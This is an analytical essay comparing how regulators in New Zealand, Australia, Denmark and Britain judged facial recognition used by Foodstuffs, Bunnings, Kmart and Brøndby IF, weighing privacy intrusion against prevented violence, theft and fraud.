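Foodstuffs North Island, the franchisor of more than 300 stores, presented facial recognition as a way to keep people safe. After an investigation by the consumer group Consumer NZ, Deputy Privacy Commissioner Liz MacPherson said the company did not appear to have recorded whether the cameras made people safer. Her office did not want a national rollout without a trial. The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024, while Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster conducted an inquiry.

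The cameras scanned everyone who came in, and the software compared each face with a list of past offenders at that store. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* gives the totals, RNZ's *New Zealand* (2025) reports the misidentifications, and the company's 2026 assessment estimates the number of incidents prevented.

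| Foodstuffs trial | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat scans of the same person | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Alerts that staff confirmed | 1,208 |
| Shoppers whom staff wrongly approached | 9 |
| Of those, shoppers whom staff asked to leave | 2 |
| Serious incidents prevented (estimate) | about 115 |

These figures amount to about 42,000 scans per store per day. Few supermarkets have that many visitors, so the system must have scanned many shoppers several times per visit. Each store had an alert about once every three days. Staff did not confirm 31% of the alerts, whereas only 0.6% of London's alerts in 2025 were false. The human check therefore mattered far more in the supermarkets, and it sometimes failed, as nine shoppers were wrongly approached.

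Scarlatti, an analytics firm, evaluated the trial and estimated that the cameras reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. The 115 incidents prevented amount to about one for every ten confirmed matches and one for every two million scans. Serious harmful behaviour includes verbal abuse and disorderly conduct as well as assault, so these incidents are on average much less severe than the stabbings in the earlier examples.

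The trial compared stores with and without the cameras, which makes it better evidence than London's arrest totals. But in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen criticises the poor quality of some watchlist images, changes to the method during the trial, and weaker reporting by the comparison stores. The gap in reporting would distort a comparison of trends if it widened or narrowed during the trial, but not if it stayed constant.

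Webster found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high, because the system captured every visitor's face, but thought the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. He also accepted that the cameras had reduced serious violence. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists the safeguards, most of which clearly affect either the intrusion or the benefit.

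| Safeguard | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|
| Immediate deletion of images that match nobody | Most shoppers lose very little privacy |
| A list limited to people who had behaved in a seriously harmful way, especially violently | Each correct alert is likely to prevent more harm |
| No children or vulnerable people on the list | People least responsible for their conduct are spared a public confrontation |
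| No sharing of lists between stores | A person banned from one shop can still buy food in another |
| Match threshold raised from 90% to 92.5% during the trial | Fewer false alerts |
| Two trained employees check each alert | Fewer wrongful approaches |

For any permanent or wider use, Webster required the company to make its written procedures match what stores did, keep reviewing whether the cameras were justified, and measure whether skin tone affected accuracy or how staff responded. Developers had trained the software abroad, so he could not be confident that it worked equally well for Māori and Pacific people. He also said these risks matter more in supermarkets because people need to shop there.

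According to interest.co.nz, the inquiry described the system as a form of profiling, since the stores target people for past behaviour that does not always predict what they will do next. The safeguards do not remove this concern, and the estimate that the system prevented one incident for every ten confirmed matches fits it. Most people on the list probably came in to buy groceries, although some may have behaved themselves because staff were watching them.

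### Public and private benefit

New Zealand has since adopted a Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which applies to shops, clubs and most other organisations. Before collecting biometric data, an organisation must have a lawful purpose, show that the processing is effective and that no alternative with less privacy risk would reasonably achieve that purpose, and adopt reasonable safeguards. It must also believe, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate, taking into account the degree of privacy risk, whether the benefit outweighs that risk, and the cultural effects on Māori.

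The code then sets a standard that depends on who benefits. A benefit to the public, or a clear benefit to the people scanned, needs only to outweigh the privacy risk, while a private benefit to the organisation must outweigh it substantially. This addresses the problem of an operator that gains from its own decision, because a company cannot give its savings from prevented theft the same weight as public safety.

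An organisation may also run a trial before it has to show that the processing is effective. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* contrasts this with Australian law. Allowing trials makes sense when there is so little good evidence that the technology works, though customers lose privacy during a trial even if it fails.

Foodstuffs applied the code to itself in August 2026 and concluded that its cameras were necessary and proportionate. It counted a safer store as a public benefit, and its legal compliance and lower losses from theft as private benefits. But it listed all three together as reasons, so the assessment does not establish whether safety alone would justify the scans.

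That question has become more pressing. The current rules let stores list people who steal or try to steal high-value items, damage property, breach a trespass notice, or assault or threaten others. By July 2026, Scarlatti estimated that the cameras had cut serious harm by 13%, shoplifting by 23% and breaches of trespass notices by 31%, and had prevented about 369 serious incidents since the trial began. The largest estimated reductions were in trespass and shoplifting rather than violence. A store could settle the question by asking whether it would still scan every customer if its list contained only violent and threatening people.

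The company's treatment of alternatives is also weak. It had tried guards who relied on memory, extra security, staff training, better store layouts and fog cannons, and it considered weapon detection and CCTV that flags suspicious behaviour. It judged them all inadequate because none could identify previous offenders before they offended again. But it had defined its purpose as stopping repeat offences through early identification, and hardly anything except facial recognition could do that. If the aim were fewer assaults, weapon detection or more guards would be real alternatives.

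The South Island company also cited the North Island results, from a "comparable retail setting", when it began its own trial in three Christchurch supermarkets in October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. That may be reasonable for similar shops in similar areas, but a store with little violence has less to prevent and still scans the same share of its customers.

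### Violence and theft at Bunnings

Australian law normally requires consent before a company collects biometric data. One exception applies if the company suspects unlawful activity and reasonably believes that collecting the data is necessary to take appropriate action. The regulator assesses necessity through the usual proportionality steps of suitability, alternatives and balancing.

Bunnings, a hardware chain, used facial recognition in more than 60 stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021. It probably scanned hundreds of thousands of people, according to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that the chain had broken the law. Customers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, and the company lacked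 proper training and policies. Kind accepted that the system might reduce violence and theft, but considered it more than was reasonably required to deal with them, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*.

On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can remake government decisions, overturned the central finding. It accepted that Bunnings faced serious violence and theft by repeat offenders, in large stores stocked with axes, drills and screwdrivers that customers could use as weapons. Bunnings had estimated that the top 10% of offenders caused at least 66% of its theft losses, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Crime 'entitled' Bunnings to snag shoppers' facial data*. If a few people cause most of the losses, a short list can cover much of the problem, but the estimate does not measure how often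 the cameras detected them.

The tribunal still called the scans a "significant intrusion" on privacy. It gave weight to the company's data security and to how little data it kept. The system took an average of 4.17 milliseconds to delete the data of customers who matched nobody, according to Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*. The law applied despite this speed, because the tribunal agreed with Kind that even data held for milliseconds has been collected.

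LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* points out that Kind and the tribunal used the same legal framework but differed on the facts. They also disagreed about how much the system's limited effectiveness should count against it. Kind thought the cameras achieved too little to justify scanning every customer. The tribunal thought protecting staff justified a very brief scan, even if the cameras solved only part of the problem.

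Bunnings won only in part. The tribunal upheld findings that the chain had not properly informed customers and lacked adequate policies, and held that it should have carried out a formal written risk assessment. Kind did not appeal. In OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she advised retailers to treat the ruling as a case study, not a green light.

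### Refund fraud at Kmart

Kmart, a discount chain, tried facial recognition in 28 Australian stores between June 2020 and July 2022 to catch people seeking refunds for goods they had not paid for. The system photographed every customer at the entrance and again at the returns counter. If a refund looked suspicious, staff could find footage of the customer coming in, presumably to see whether they had been carrying the item.

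Kmart's system needed more data than the one at Bunnings. To match a customer at the counter with the same customer at the door, it had to keep the faces of everyone who entered, including those who never asked for a refund. Kmart also kept a list of people suspected of refund fraud and shared it among the 28 stores.

Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, ruled that Kmart had acted unlawfully. She accepted that refund fraud was happening and that the manager responsible sincerely believed the cameras were necessary, but she found that the belief was not reasonable:

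1. *Suitability.* The system was only partly suitable, because it could detect some kinds of refund fraud and not others. It had prevented few frauds, worth little in total.
2. *Alternatives.* Kmart could have put the returns counter at or before the entrance, tagged its goods, hired more loss-prevention staff, or required proof of purchase and identification.
3. *Proportionality.* The system collected sensitive data from many thousands of people whom nobody suspected, in order to catch a far smaller number.

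Kmart argued that an alternative counts only if it is equally effective. Kind rejected this, since shops normally use several layers of security and milder methods may work well enough together. She also refused to let the company define its "appropriate action" as checking footage and comparing customers with its list, because then only facial recognition could carry it out. The same objection applies to the way Foodstuffs dismissed weapon detection.

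The strongest point in Kmart's favour is that the alternatives may expose staff to more abuse. From August 2024 the chain required proof of purchase for refunds when customers changed their minds. Its owner, Wesfarmers, said that threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85% between then and March 2025, compared with 28% for other threatening incidents, according to iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*. The new refund policy is a more likely cause than the loss of the cameras, which Wesfarmers blamed, because Kmart had switched them off two years earlier. If so, the method that protected customers' privacy exposed employees to more abuse, and the proportionality test should take that into account. Kind replied that refusing a refund can cause conflict whatever method staff use, and that an outward-facing counter would leave them fewer refunds to refuse.

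I find one of Kind's comparisons less convincing. She compared the value of the prevented fraud with Kmart's annual revenue of A$9.2 billion, which made the fraud look minimal. By that comparison, a corner shop could scan its customers over losses too small to justify scanning at a large chain. The number of customers scanned for each fraud prevented would be a better measure, because it relates the benefit to the privacy lost. Kmart would probably have done badly on that too. Its case is still open, with tribunal hearings due in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

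### Banned fans at Brøndby

Brøndby IF, the Danish football club that Negri and colleagues could not place on their grid, needed permission to scan about 14,000 spectators per match for up to 100 banned fans. Danish law lets a private body process biometric data to identify people only if substantial public interests require it and the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, approves. On 24 May 2019 Datatilsynet gave the club permission, which the club's lawyers, DLA Piper, describe as the first of its kind in Denmark.

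Lund (2019) reports in *Danish DPA approves Automated Facial Recognition* that the Danish data protection authority expected the cameras to enforce bans better than manual checks, and shorter queues to lower the risk of unrest among impatient fans. The case for necessity is fairly good, because a steward watching thousands of people arrive within an hour or so can hardly remember 100 faces.

The balance is less clear because a stadium ban is a club's own sanction, not a criminal conviction. The authority dealt with this by controlling the list. Its permit requires the club to impose bans on objective and proportionate grounds, and limits the cameras to specified football matches. The authority therefore did not have to rank a banned fan against a thief or a murderer, but it left open how much harm the average banned fan would do.

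The ratio of people scanned to people found may have been no worse than in London. If only ten of the 100 banned fans tried to get in, the cameras would find one listed person for every 1,400 faces scanned, the same as the Metropolitan Police's average. But Lund notes that the cameras cover the public area in front of the entrances, so they can also scan people who are not going to the match.

According to Datatilsynet, Brøndby asked to use the cameras to identify people who break the rules after entering lawfully, because stewards who try to seize them in the stands may put themselves or others in danger. The authority widened the permit in 2023. Viaplay's *Superligaklubber får grønt lys til ansigtsgenkendelse* reports that the authority let the whole top division use the technology in 2025, after FC Copenhagen had found 44 rule-breakers in half a year. The authority refused the second division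 because the public interest did not make the cameras necessary there, and it also refused their use for internationals at other stadiums. Supporters of a complete ban could cite the expansion as an example of limits loosening, but the refusals show that a regulator who must approve each step can still stop one.

### Which facts moved the decisions

| Operator | People scanned | People listed | Harm targeted | Result |
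|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foodstuffs, 25 supermarkets | 226 million scans, many of the same people | Past offenders at the same store | Violence, threats and abuse, with some theft | Lawful, with safeguards |
| Bunnings, more than 60 stores | Probably hundreds of thousands | Repeat offenders | Violence and serious theft | Unlawful in 2024; scans justified on review, but notice and policies inadequate |
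| Kmart, 28 stores | Tens or hundreds of thousands | People suspected of refund fraud, shared between stores | Refund fraud | Unlawful; under review |
| Brøndby, one stadium | About 14,000 per match | Up to 100 banned fans | Disorder at matches | Allowed, with conditions |

Foodstuffs made by far the most scans and passed, while Kmart scanned fewer people and failed, so the number of people scanned does not explain the results. Every decision-maker in New Zealand and Australia treated scanning all customers as a serious intrusion, but none set a number above which it became excessive. They seem to have cared more about whether the system scanned everyone than about how many people that was.

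Violence mattered much more than financial loss. Foodstuffs and Bunnings could point to assaults and threats against staff, while Kmart relied mainly on its losses from fraudulent returns, even though some of the people making them were violent. OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the guidance that followed the Bunnings ruling, tells retailers to distinguish serious threats from retail fraud and to consider the safety problems of each store. A chain with violence in five shops therefore cannot simply rely on those incidents to justify cameras in 50 others.

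Rapid deletion helped an operator's case but did not decide it. Bunnings deleted unmatched faces in milliseconds, and Commissioner Kind still ruled against it. Kmart was in a worse position because it needed to keep everyone's face, and stronger database security would not have changed the system's purpose.

Good evidence of effectiveness helped, though it was not essential. Foodstuffs had an independent trial, but the tribunal accepted the cameras at Bunnings despite their limited effectiveness. Kind herself agreed that a company could reasonably believe a system was necessary before it had proof. This gives companies little incentive to measure results unless a regulator insists, as New Zealand's did.

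### Britain's planned code for private users

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced a separate legal code for businesses, including shops, that use facial recognition against crime. The Home Office says the code should make them use the technology responsibly and in a way that complements police work. Ministers have not yet written the code, so it is not known whether it will set a minimum level of harm.

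The hardest case for the code will be scanning used only to prevent theft. If the code permits scanning for any shoplifter, almost every large shop could qualify. If it permits scanning only for violent thieves, some shops could not scan for nonviolent thieves who cost them a great deal, and staff might have to confront those thieves without warning. New Zealand's rule takes a middle course, where theft can count but a private gain must substantially outweigh the loss of privacy.

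The code will also need a rule on whether shops may share lists. Foodstuffs keeps each list within one store, and gives information from its system to the police only when the law requires it. A British rule that businesses should complement policing might encourage wider sharing. Sharing would help find a violent offender who moves between shops, but a single mistaken entry could shut an innocent person out of every supermarket in town.
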